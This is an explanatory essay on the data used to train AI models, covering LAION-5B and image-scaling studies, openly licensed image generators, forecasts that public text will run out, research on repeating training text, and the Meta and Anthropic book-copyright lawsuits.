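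Models trained on 400 million of these pairs matched CLIP or came close, which suggests that OpenAI's private collection contained nothing essential that these pairs lacked. But LAION had used CLIP to choose the pairs, so its dataset partly reflected how CLIP scored the match between captions and images.

LAION published links to the images instead of copies, so a developer who wanted to train on LAION-5B had to download the images again from their owners' sites. An old Common Crawl archive can be enough for training on text, but it contains only the addresses of images.

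The best-known use of LAION-5B was to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. Its developers used subsets of the dataset, including one chosen for attractive images. During training, the software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove it with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it, guided by a user's caption. *Opt-In Art* (2024) estimates that 32.9% of the images in the subset used to train version 1.4, or more than 191 million, contain artwork. Schuhmann and colleagues had advised against using LAION-5B in deployed products without careful study of the models trained on it, partly because harmful images were likely to get past their filters.

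### What more images buy

A corpus of this size is useful partly because it contains so many different things. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's performance on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in training. The researchers searched five training corpora for 4,029 concepts from standard tests, counting an image only if the concept appeared in both the picture and the caption. They compared these counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

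Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a bird raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% takes 100,000. Each further 10-point gain takes ten times as many examples. Finding that many is hard because more than two-thirds of concepts barely appeared in the corpora, and largely the same ones were rare in each. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, including wormsnakes and eggnog, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

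A wormsnake may also be harder to recognise than a cat for reasons unrelated to training data, and a correlation across concepts can't fully separate the two explanations. Udandarao and colleagues ruled out some alternatives. The trend held when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. Larger models did somewhat better on rare concepts than the trend predicted, so model size helps as well as data.

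Image models need even more varied training data to handle combinations of concepts. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on synthetic pictures that each paired an ImageNet object with an accessory. CLIP's accuracy rose with how often the two had appeared together in training, relative to chance (a correlation of 0.97), and was 14 percentage points higher for common pairs than for uncommon ones.

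Developers can also train a model more often on the rare pictures they already have. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) did this with 400 million LAION pairs. Its model beat a baseline on rare concepts after seeing half as many samples, and did almost as well on common ones. Some concepts also did not fit the straight-line relationship between frequency and accuracy, including common ones with poor accuracy. Repeating rare pictures reduces the need for more scraping, but only if the corpus already contains some pictures of the concept, such as wormsnakes.

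*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest test of scale. The researchers collected 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as in the largest datasets reported before, and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. Every model saw 100 billion examples in total, so those trained on the smallest set went through it 100 times. This kept compute equal and changed only the number of different pairs. The table gives error rates for the largest model.

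| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming ImageNet objects | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Matching photos to captions (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Locating household photos (Dollar Street) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Locating photos from varied regions (GeoDE, by country) | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |

The last 90 billion pairs made little difference on the first two tests, which draw mostly on Western pictures, and the change across all such tests was not statistically significant. But the models kept getting better at identifying where a photograph came from and at matching pictures with captions in less common languages. They improved a lot in Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the data.

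Here too, developers could get part of the gain without collecting more pages. When Wang and colleagues raised each of seven less common languages to 1% of the training examples, results improved in those languages and fell slightly in the others. A CLIP filter like LAION's improved results on the Western tests but worsened them on cultural diversity, so LAION may have discarded some of the data needed for a more international model.

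The claim that only the web supplies enough material is therefore weak for a model that needs to recognise common objects, but much stronger for one that needs to recognise a kitchen in rural India. These experiments concern models that recognise images, and a model that generates them may need a different amount of data.

### Training on openly licensed images

In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) tested whether an image generator could be trained without unlicensed images. They had practical reasons as well as legal ones. Many links in LAION's English set had died, leaving about 1.1 billion usable images out of roughly 2 billion. LAION's datasets were also no longer public because they contained child sexual abuse material.

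The team scraped high-resolution Flickr photographs with Creative Commons licences, excluding those whose licences forbid adaptations. That left 67 million images, of which 26 million could also be used commercially. Fewer than a third had any alt text, so the team used a captioning model, BLIP-2, to describe them all, which took about 1,120 hours of computing on a single chip. Its captions were often better than those from the web. For a picture labelled "Latest 1PC Transparent Gradient Color Voile Window Curtain" in LAION, BLIP-2 wrote "A living room with a white couch and curtains".

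However, only the images used to train CommonCanvas's generator were openly licensed. BLIP-2 had been trained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION, and the part of CommonCanvas that processes a user's prompt had also been trained on LAION.

Before training their own model, Gokaslan and colleagues tested how many images a generator needs. They trained versions of Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.1 billion, 90 million, 10 million and 1 million LAION images. Automatic quality scores fell only for the version trained on 1 million. Those scores were based on everyday scenes, so they could easily miss a loss of rare concepts of the kind Udandarao and colleagues studied.

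The team then showed people pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, one by CommonCanvas and one by the public Stable Diffusion 2. People preferred the smaller CommonCanvas models 37% and 38% of the time. They showed no statistically significant preference between Stable Diffusion 2 and a larger CommonCanvas model trained on all 67 million images. But the larger model had about three times as many parameters in its main network as Stable Diffusion 2, which accounted for some of the improvement. A fairer comparison would have used an equally large model trained on scraped images. CommonCanvas was also weaker at faces, paintings and general photography, and its training photographs were about a decade old.

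Training on openly licensed images didn't stop models from generating famous characters either. Gokaslan and colleagues found their model less likely than Stable Diffusion 2 to do so, but *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader from a CommonCanvas model trained on the commercial-use images. One likely reason is that a Flickr user can put an open licence on a photograph of someone in a Spider-Man costume without owning the rights to Spider-Man.

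Later work also suggests that developers can train on tens of millions of images rather than billions. *MONET* (2026) reduced a pool of 2.9 billion images to 103.8 million, and a generator trained only on those was competitive with many existing models at following prompts. It also beat one trained on a random sample of the same size from the pool. The comparison didn't depend on the images' licences, so it is evidence about quantity and selection. Models can now caption any photograph, so the free labels that first drew developers to web images matter less. Machine-written captions have become common, although *Wan-Image* (2026) still mixes raw web captions with them.

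### Licensed models and company claims

Companies with picture libraries can avoid scraping. *Dream machine* (2026) lists Adobe's Firefly Image Model 5, generators from Bria and Getty Images, and Moonvalley's video model Marey as alternatives trained on licensed material, plus openly licensed and public-domain work in Adobe's case. The list is based on the companies' descriptions of their training data and doesn't measure the quality of the pictures.

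F Lite, from the stock-image company Freepik and the start-up Fal, is easier to examine because its developers released the model itself. *F Lite* (Ryu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 billion and 10 billion parameters, trained on about 80 million images from Freepik's own collection. Training took two months on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *F Lite is an open AI image model built for copyright safety*. That is more than 90,000 chip-hours, so training still took a lot of computing power despite the smaller dataset.

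Freepik's *F Lite* announcement calls F Lite potentially the largest publicly available model of its kind, a claim about size and licensing. On quality, a spokesperson quoted in PetaPixel's *Freepik’s AI Image Generator Was Not Trained on Stolen Images* (2025) said the goal "wasn't to outshine Midjourney or Flux", two leading generators, and the *F Lite* model card warns of malformed pictures and limited ability to draw text. F Lite shows that a company can train a large generator on 80 million licensed images. CommonCanvas is stronger evidence on quality, because people compared its pictures directly with those of a model trained on scraped images, but the model it was compared with dates from 2022.

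## The forecast that public text would run out, and tests of repeating it

Once the Chinchilla rule had tied extra computing power to extra text, the supply of text became a possible limit on AI progress. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In the revised version (2024), they moved the most likely date to 2028. The later date depends partly on training models on the same text more than once, and later experiments have produced conflicting results on how well that works for large models.

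### How much public text there is

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion pages. Common Crawl's archives suggest that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All of these inputs are uncertain. For example, Google's index might hold from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. The team varied the inputs in a simulation and got a median of 510 trillion tokens for the whole indexed web, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They estimated Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens, about a quarter of that median.

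They then made two adjustments. Based on earlier filtering experiments, they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. They also multiplied the stock by between three and five, because developers can train on the same text more than once. Earlier work had suggested that repetition could increase a corpus's effective size by up to 15 times, but only with far more passes than developers normally make.

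Taking the middle of each range gives 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9, or about 400 trillion tokens, close to what the paper expects to be available in 2028. The published summary of the revision gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective stock" counts repeated use of the same text. The amount of different text good enough for training is much smaller, between about 50 trillion and 200 trillion tokens if the web estimate of 510 trillion is right.

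The 2022 version estimated only about 10 trillion tokens because it assumed that good training data had to be roughly half books, papers and other curated text. Villalobos and colleagues explain that later experiments showed carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated collections, which raised their estimate fivefold. Allowing for repetition raised it by another factor of two to five.

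The estimate covers every language and ignores licences and opt-outs, so a developer who needs one language or respects opt-outs has much less text to use. *InfoLaw* (2026) started with 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-copies. Chinese text is scarcer, at 1.3% of web content according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*. That would be less than 7 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens before any filtering. The Chinese government plans to build national training datasets by 2028.

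### The forecast in late 2026

To predict when developers would need the whole stock, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. One continued the historical trend, in which training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. The other started from expected computing power and applied the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives

D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would therefore need about 408 trillion tokens. The team expected a run of that size in 2028, and gave an 80% chance that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. The stock would last until 2027 if developers overtrained models with five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule suggests, and until 2025 if they used a hundred times as many.

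The forecast period has begun, and published figures are still well below 300 trillion tokens. JoyAI-LLM Flash's 20.7 trillion is about 7% of that. OpenAI discloses only that GPT-6 Astra used more than 10 trillion, but the total can be roughly estimated from the model's computing power. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ operations. By the formula above, that implies 58 trillion tokens, or 129 trillion with fivefold overtraining. Even the larger figure is less than half the central estimate of the stock, though it would exceed the stock if the true size were at the bottom of the estimated range.

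A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would use 50 times as much computing power as GPT-6 Astra's. Epoch AI, the research group behind the forecast, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of this size would come in 2029. If compute grew threefold a year, as it did between GPT-3 and the largest Llama 3 model, the run would come in 2030. Both dates fall within the forecast's original window, but they assume that developers still spend their extra compute on pretraining. If the New York Times figure includes reinforcement learning, pretraining compute would have to grow more than 50-fold.

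The web grows too slowly to make much difference. Villalobos and colleagues assume that its stock of text grows by 0% to 10% a year, while developers' demand had been more than doubling. A year of new pages therefore adds little to what is already online, which weakens the claim that training needs newly collected text, at least for quantity. A developer who relies on Common Crawl could gain more by collecting older pages that it missed. Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps two quadrillion more tokens, but the team estimates that these would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, and calls training on them a grave violation of privacy.

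Villalobos and colleagues did not expect AI progress to stop when the text ran out. They calculated that enlarging models while holding the text fixed could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. They also expected developers to find other sources, including text written by models.

### Four passes and forty

Researchers call one full pass over a corpus an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of further epochs in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using models of up to about 9 billion parameters. Their formula, which Lovelace and colleagues reproduce, converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

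D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The fitted value of R* is about 15.

Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens. Four epochs means three extra passes, so the corpus is equivalent to 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) = 3.7 trillion fresh tokens. With forty epochs, or 39 extra passes, it is equivalent to 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−39/15)) = 14.9 trillion.

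| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 85% |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 8% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16 trillion | 0% |

Training for four epochs is therefore nearly as good as training once on four times as much text, and this became a common rule of thumb. The fortieth epoch takes as much computing as the first but brings only 8% of the benefit. The formula leaves out overfitting, so it never predicts that another pass will make a model worse.

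### Unlimited computing power and 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked what a developer should do with unlimited computing power but limited text. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 1,500 novels. The Chinchilla rule would suggest a model with 10 million parameters for that much text, but they mostly used models with 300 million.

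With ordinary settings, extra epochs lowered the loss for a while and then raised it. Larger models had the same problem. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues also saw this overfitting but left most of the affected runs out of their fit.

Kim and colleagues' main remedy was stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up, which makes it harder to memorise a single passage. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. The best values here were 1.6 for the 300-million-parameter model and 3.2 for the two largest. With these settings, larger models were consistently better, and the loss followed

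L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. Doubling the size of the model roughly halves its distance from 3.43, but no single model trained this way should get below that.

The researchers trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different document order, and averaged their predictions. Averaging just three models was enough to beat 3.43. Each model seems to pick up somewhat different patterns, so averaging helps more than making one model larger.

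| Recipe, using the same 200 million tokens | Loss it approaches |
|---|---|
| One ever-larger model with strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models, with settings chosen for a single model | 3.34 |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models, with settings chosen for a group | 3.27 |

Increasing both the number of models and their size without limit would lower the loss further, and the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. This figure is extrapolated from a few model sizes and small groups, not measured. Some of the gain is achievable in practice. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's improvement. In a separate test of further training on mathematical text, groups of models using 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on all 73 billion.

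Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) later improved the recipe in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by also training models to predict the next token when some of the earlier tokens were hidden. In tests with up to 400 million tokens and 1.4 billion parameters, adding this to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. It helped the largest models most, but each training step required more computation.

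Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models on a billion unique tokens and varied the batch size, which is how much text a model processes before each update to its parameters. Smaller batches make the updates noisier, which appears to discourage memorisation. They raised the useful number of epochs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 8 to 20. Regrouping the documents in every epoch and applying weight decay to more of the parameters raised it to 32. For a 153-million-parameter model, the useful number of epochs rose from 40 to 240.

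Small batches are a serious problem at large scale, though, because each correction has to wait for the one before it, and a small batch leaves little work to divide among thousands of chips. Min's extrapolation suggests that even with unlimited chips, a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years to get near its best loss. Kim and colleagues' corpus was also about a hundred-thousandth the size of JoyAI-LLM Flash's, so a fivefold saving there does not establish that a leading developer could manage with a fifth of its text.

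### Do larger models get less from repetition?

To predict overfitting as well as declining gains, Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version, the formula counts every token the model processes, repeated or not, and then adds

P × R × N/U

where P is a constant and R is again the number of extra passes. The penalty grows with each pass and with the number of parameters per unique token. Strong weight decay cut P by about 70%, which helps to explain Kim and colleagues' results.

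A fuller version, with four fitted constants in its penalty, favours larger models and fewer epochs. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, it predicted the lowest loss with 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, while Muennighoff and colleagues' law predicted it with 950 million parameters and seven epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had the lower loss, 2.88 against 2.96. They attribute the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues took from DeepMind's runs. When they refitted those constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, the two analyses agreed. Lovelace and colleagues' main experiments went up to 1 billion parameters and 16 epochs, and they do not claim that the constants hold at the scale of leading models.

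Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text. A second epoch was worth between 87% and 102% as much as new text. The penalty for further epochs depended on R × N/U, as did Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. This explains much of the apparent conflict between earlier studies. N/U rises when the model grows but the corpus doesn't, and the best number of epochs then fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. Growing the corpus in proportion to the model keeps N/U constant and the best number of epochs nearly constant. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) mentions another study that held the number of tokens per parameter fixed, in which larger models even did slightly better with more repetition.

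On this account, repetition should be much less harmful for leading models than for the small models in these experiments. Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter model had 1.5 parameters per unique token, whereas the largest Llama 3 model has 0.027. Chai and Xiong also give a rule for the number of epochs at which the average repeated token falls to half the value of a fresh one:

epochs ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

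D includes repeated tokens. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion unique tokens, like the largest Llama 3, the rule gives between 11 and 12 epochs.

Qin and colleagues would predict something very different for the same model. They kept the form of Muennighoff and colleagues' formula but let R* shrink as models and corpora grow:

R* = e^10.93 × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, R* is about 2, and they consider the four-epoch rule roughly right. For the largest Llama 3 model, R* is only about 0.2. At that value, repeating Meta's 15 trillion tokens any number of times would be worth no more than adding about 3 trillion new ones.

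Chai and Xiong's method is more direct because they read the value of repeated text from measured losses, whereas Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted formula. Once a model's loss has nearly stopped falling, a tiny error in such a formula produces a large error in the inferred value. But Chai and Xiong's main set of models goes up to only 361 million parameters and Qin and colleagues' to 600 million, so applying either rule to Llama 3 means extrapolating several hundredfold or more. If Qin and colleagues are right, the factor of three to five in the 300-trillion-token estimate is too high for the largest models, and their usable stock is much closer to the amount of unique text.

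### Repeating good text or adding worse text

A developer who runs short of good text can repeat it or accept worse text. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model whose developers made four passes over 570 billion high-quality tokens, because this had worked better in their earlier experiments than one pass through a larger, poorer corpus. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that a 350-million-parameter German-language model trained repeatedly on a small, information-rich corpus stayed well ahead of one that kept receiving new, randomly chosen text. A 1-billion-parameter model also improved when its developers doubled its training on the small corpus from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens.

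A corpus can be too small for repetition to work. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compares training on the top 1% of documents by quality with training on the top 10%. The top 1% gave better results early in training, but after 30 billion tokens its loss was 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the top 10%. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) similarly argues that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, and that tiny collections of excellent text lack variety.

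With enough computing power, even bad text may be worth keeping. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on 670 million tokens of Common Crawl text with training on five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text after enough training. Larger models also benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

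The computing power needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text rises quickly with the size of the corpus. In a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook one of the standard filters after about one epoch on 670 million tokens, but only after ten epochs on 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that a 240-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl would need about 10³⁰ operations, a thousand times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Filtering therefore still makes sense for today's developers. But if the extrapolation is right, the share of the web that is good enough for training would rise with computing power, rather than staying fixed at 10% to 40% as Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Developers would then have a reason to use pages they now throw away. Common Crawl's archives already contain many of those pages, so using them wouldn't necessarily require new scraping.

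### When text costs money

All of these experiments take the corpus as given. A developer who licenses text has to decide how to split its budget between text and computing power. Bryant and Liu calculated the best split of a fixed budget at several text prices. The table lists each price as the number of training operations that the developer could buy for the cost of one token.

| Price of a token, in operations | Best model size | Unique tokens | Epochs | Share of budget spent on text | Loss |
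|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 0% | 2.14 |
| 10¹⁰ (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 12% | 2.14 |
| 10¹² (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 63% | 2.30 |
| 10¹³ (expert-written text or simulations) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 86% | 2.66 |

As text becomes more expensive, the developer buys less of it, repeats it more and trains a smaller model, because a large one would overfit. At the assumed price of licensed text, the best corpus is about a fiftieth the size it would be if text were free, and the model trained on it is noticeably worse.

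Bryant and Liu offer this as an illustration. They took some constants from DeepMind's law but chose the ones for overfitting themselves, so that overfitting would matter at this scale. They also assumed the prices, and 1,250 epochs is well beyond anything in the language-model experiments above. Still, the example gives a reason to separate "necessary" from "cheaper", because in it a developer who has to pay for text can still train a model, but gets a worse one for the same money.

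## Books in the Meta and Anthropic lawsuits: why developers wanted them and how they got them

Bryant and Liu had to assume a price for text, but two lawsuits in California show how Meta and Anthropic weighed paying for it against downloading it for free. In *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, book authors sued over the training of the Llama and Claude models, and both companies had to disclose internal messages. Both companies had downloaded millions of books from shadow libraries, websites that give away copyrighted books without permission. Both had also considered licensing, and Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of print books.

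### What books were worth to Meta

Common Crawl supplied about two-thirds of the text for Llama 1 and Llama 2, according to the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), in which Judge Vince Chhabria decided most of the Meta case. The rest included Wikipedia, computer code, scientific papers and two book collections. Meta's staff wanted more books. One employee called books the "best resources we can think of", and another wrote that it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP".

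Developers wanted books partly because they are long. By the figures Villalobos and colleagues used, an average web page holds about 1,750 tokens, while a 100,000-word novel holds about 130,000. A character from the first chapter may return in the twentieth, so the next token of a novel can depend on something tens of thousands of tokens earlier. Training on such text helps a model handle long documents and conversations. Books also tend to be better written than web pages.

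But books can't supply as much text as the web. Seven million books of that length, about as many as Anthropic downloaded, would hold 0.9 trillion tokens, or 6% of what Meta used for Llama 3. Matching Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take about 115 million books.

Meta's tests of how much books help gave mixed results. In autumn 2022 it downloaded more than two million works of fiction from Library Genesis, or LibGen, to find out whether such books were worth licensing. By December the team had concluded that the benefit was "negligible" and the legal limitations significant, according to a message quoted in *Plaintiffs’ Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025).

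Other Meta documents in the case report larger gains from ablation experiments, which compare models trained with and without a particular kind of data. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, adding science, technology and fiction books improved Llama's result by 4.5%, and adding only fiction improved it by 6%. On SIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, the gains reached 5.5%.

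Neither test requires a model to read anything long, so they may miss the main benefit of books. Oddly, fiction alone helped more than fiction with science and technology. That may be chance, or the extra books may have been less useful for BoolQ. Gains of about 5% on two tests show that books were useful, and a developer in close competition might well pay for them, but the gains don't show that Llama would have failed without books. The authors point out that Meta had also trained models without LibGen, and argue that the pirated books made Llama only marginally better than some of its competitors.

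### Why Meta stopped trying to license books

Meta first tried to pay for licences. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on them, and the company approached several large publishers. Chhabria lists the difficulties it met. Authors usually hold the right to license their books for AI training, so publishers often couldn't sell it, and no organisation licensed these rights for authors collectively. Publishers that did hold the rights had them only for certain regions. Some publishers never replied, and only one proposed a price.

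In messages quoted in The Atlantic's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI’s Pirated-Books Problem* (2025), a Meta researcher called one possible licensing deal "unreasonably expensive", and a manager complained that suppliers took more than four weeks to deliver data. An engineering director worried that licensing even one book would weaken Meta's legal argument that it could use books without a licence.

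In spring 2023, Meta decided to train on LibGen after the question had gone up to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. An engineer compared LibGen with the catalogue of a publisher that Meta was considering paying and found that LibGen already had about 90% of the books. Meta then dropped the deal. Licensing did pose practical difficulties, but the comparison suggests that Meta also had little reason to solve them because it already had most of the books.

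Meta's later plans support that reading. In 2024 Meta downloaded Anna's Archive, a larger collection of shadow libraries, and estimated that its own collection still held only 5% of the world's book content. According to the *Plaintiffs' Reply*, a strategy document from June 2024 proposed licensing 10% to 20% of the text for Llama 4. Meta would approach only the publishers with the most books missing from its collection. The document also listed text deals that competitors had signed with News Corp, the Financial Times and The Atlantic. In court, however, Meta argued that no market for licensing the authors' books as training data existed or was likely to develop.

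### How Anthropic moved from downloading to buying

Anthropic started with downloads. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup, gives the sequence:

| Date | Source | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Books3, a pirated collection | 196,640 |
| June 2021 | LibGen | at least 5 million |
| July 2022 | Pirate Library Mirror | at least 2 million |
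| From 2024 | Print copies, bought and scanned | millions |

Alsup writes that Anthropic could have bought books from the start but preferred to avoid what chief executive Dario Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later became less willing to train on pirated books for legal reasons, but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world".

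Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued, since another large technology company soon made a deal with a major publisher. Instead, Anthropic bought print books, many of them second-hand, in bulk from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages into searchable files and threw away the paper.

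Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of books, so a typical copy probably cost dollars or tens of dollars. Buying also avoided most of the problems that had stopped Meta, because a second-hand bookseller doesn't need to hold AI training rights and a buyer doesn't have to find the author. But Anthropic still had no licence to train on the books, and authors earn nothing from a second-hand sale. The purchases are therefore evidence that developers don't need pirated copies, but they don't show that a developer can train without unlicensed text.

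For his ruling, Alsup also accepted the authors' evidence that Anthropic could have trained its models without books by spending more on staff writers to produce good examples, engineers to improve bad ones, and electricity for more training. Anthropic had come to see books as the most cost-effective way to build a leading model.

### Two rulings and a settlement

In his ruling of 23 June 2025, Alsup treated three kinds of copying separately. He held that training on books was fair use because it was reasonably necessary for a very different purpose from reading, whether or not it was strictly necessary. Scanning books the company had bought was also fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper one and stayed inside the company. Downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use. Alsup doubted that any developer could show that it was reasonably necessary to download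 a pirated copy of a book it could have bought.

The judge ordered a trial over the pirated library. Before the trial, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the downloaded files. That figure is a poor guide to what a licence would cost, because the settlement covered past copying, for which US law allows damages far above the price of a book, and gave Anthropic no right to train on the books in future.

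Chhabria ruled two days after Alsup. He also found that the training was fair use, but only because the 13 authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their sales. He expected that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases, because a model can produce endless competing books and so reduce what authors earn. Alsup had compared this to the competition that results from teaching schoolchildren to write well, which copyright doesn't prevent. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model, unlike teaching children, lets one person produce countless books.

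Their disagreement affects how much necessity matters. If Alsup is right, a developer can buy a book once and train on it, so it rarely needs a licence. If Chhabria is right, many developers will have to license books or do without them. Neither ruling binds Judge Stein in the OpenAI cases.

### The Norwegian experiment

Meta tested books for its own purposes, and the public knows its results only through a lawsuit. The Norwegian government commissioned a more open test because it was considering whether to compensate authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 models with 7 billion parameters each.

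The researchers assembled a base corpus of 40 billion words from web crawls, Wikipedia, computer code, government reports and older books and newspapers. Their extended corpus of 82 billion words added 26 billion words of copyrighted books and newspapers, plus more foreign-language text to keep the balance of languages the same. They then trained one model on each corpus for about 256 billion tokens, or three passes over the base corpus and two over the extended one.

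If Muennighoff and colleagues' formula holds here, most of the extended corpus's advantage came from the kind of text rather than the amount. The extended corpus was twice as large, but by their formula two or three passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text, so the extra size was worth only about 3% more tokens.

To compare types of text, the team trained the base model further on different groups of books and newspapers. The table shows how average scores changed from the base model's on 28 tasks, including reading comprehension, general knowledge, translation and summarising.

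| Copyrighted text added | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Everything, from the start of training | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books originally written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone gave nearly the whole gain, with half as many words as the books. The models in every row but the first had about 16% more training than the base model they were compared with, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training, though the fiction model had the same extra amount and got worse.

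This may not contradict Meta's finding that fiction helped most on BoolQ, because Meta's figure comes from a single English test and the Norwegian tasks hardly measured storytelling. Fiction did make the Norwegian model's writing more varied, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for tests of creative writing and understanding of plots. The value of fiction therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

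The benefit of copyrighted text nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, instead of from random parameters. Mistral may already have been trained on so much text that more made little difference, in which case a large enough general corpus makes copyrighted books and newspapers less important. Or its undisclosed training data may already have contained similar books and articles, in which case Mistral had already gained the benefit of training on such text. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

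The study shows that some of the most useful text can come from sources other than the web, but not how a model would do without the web, because the base corpus included a lot of scraped text. Norwegian publishers must deposit their works with the National Library, which had digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. Broadcasters and newspaper groups supplied other material by agreement. The researchers didn't have to scrape the books and newspapers that improved their models, and they had Norwegian rights holders' consent to use them.

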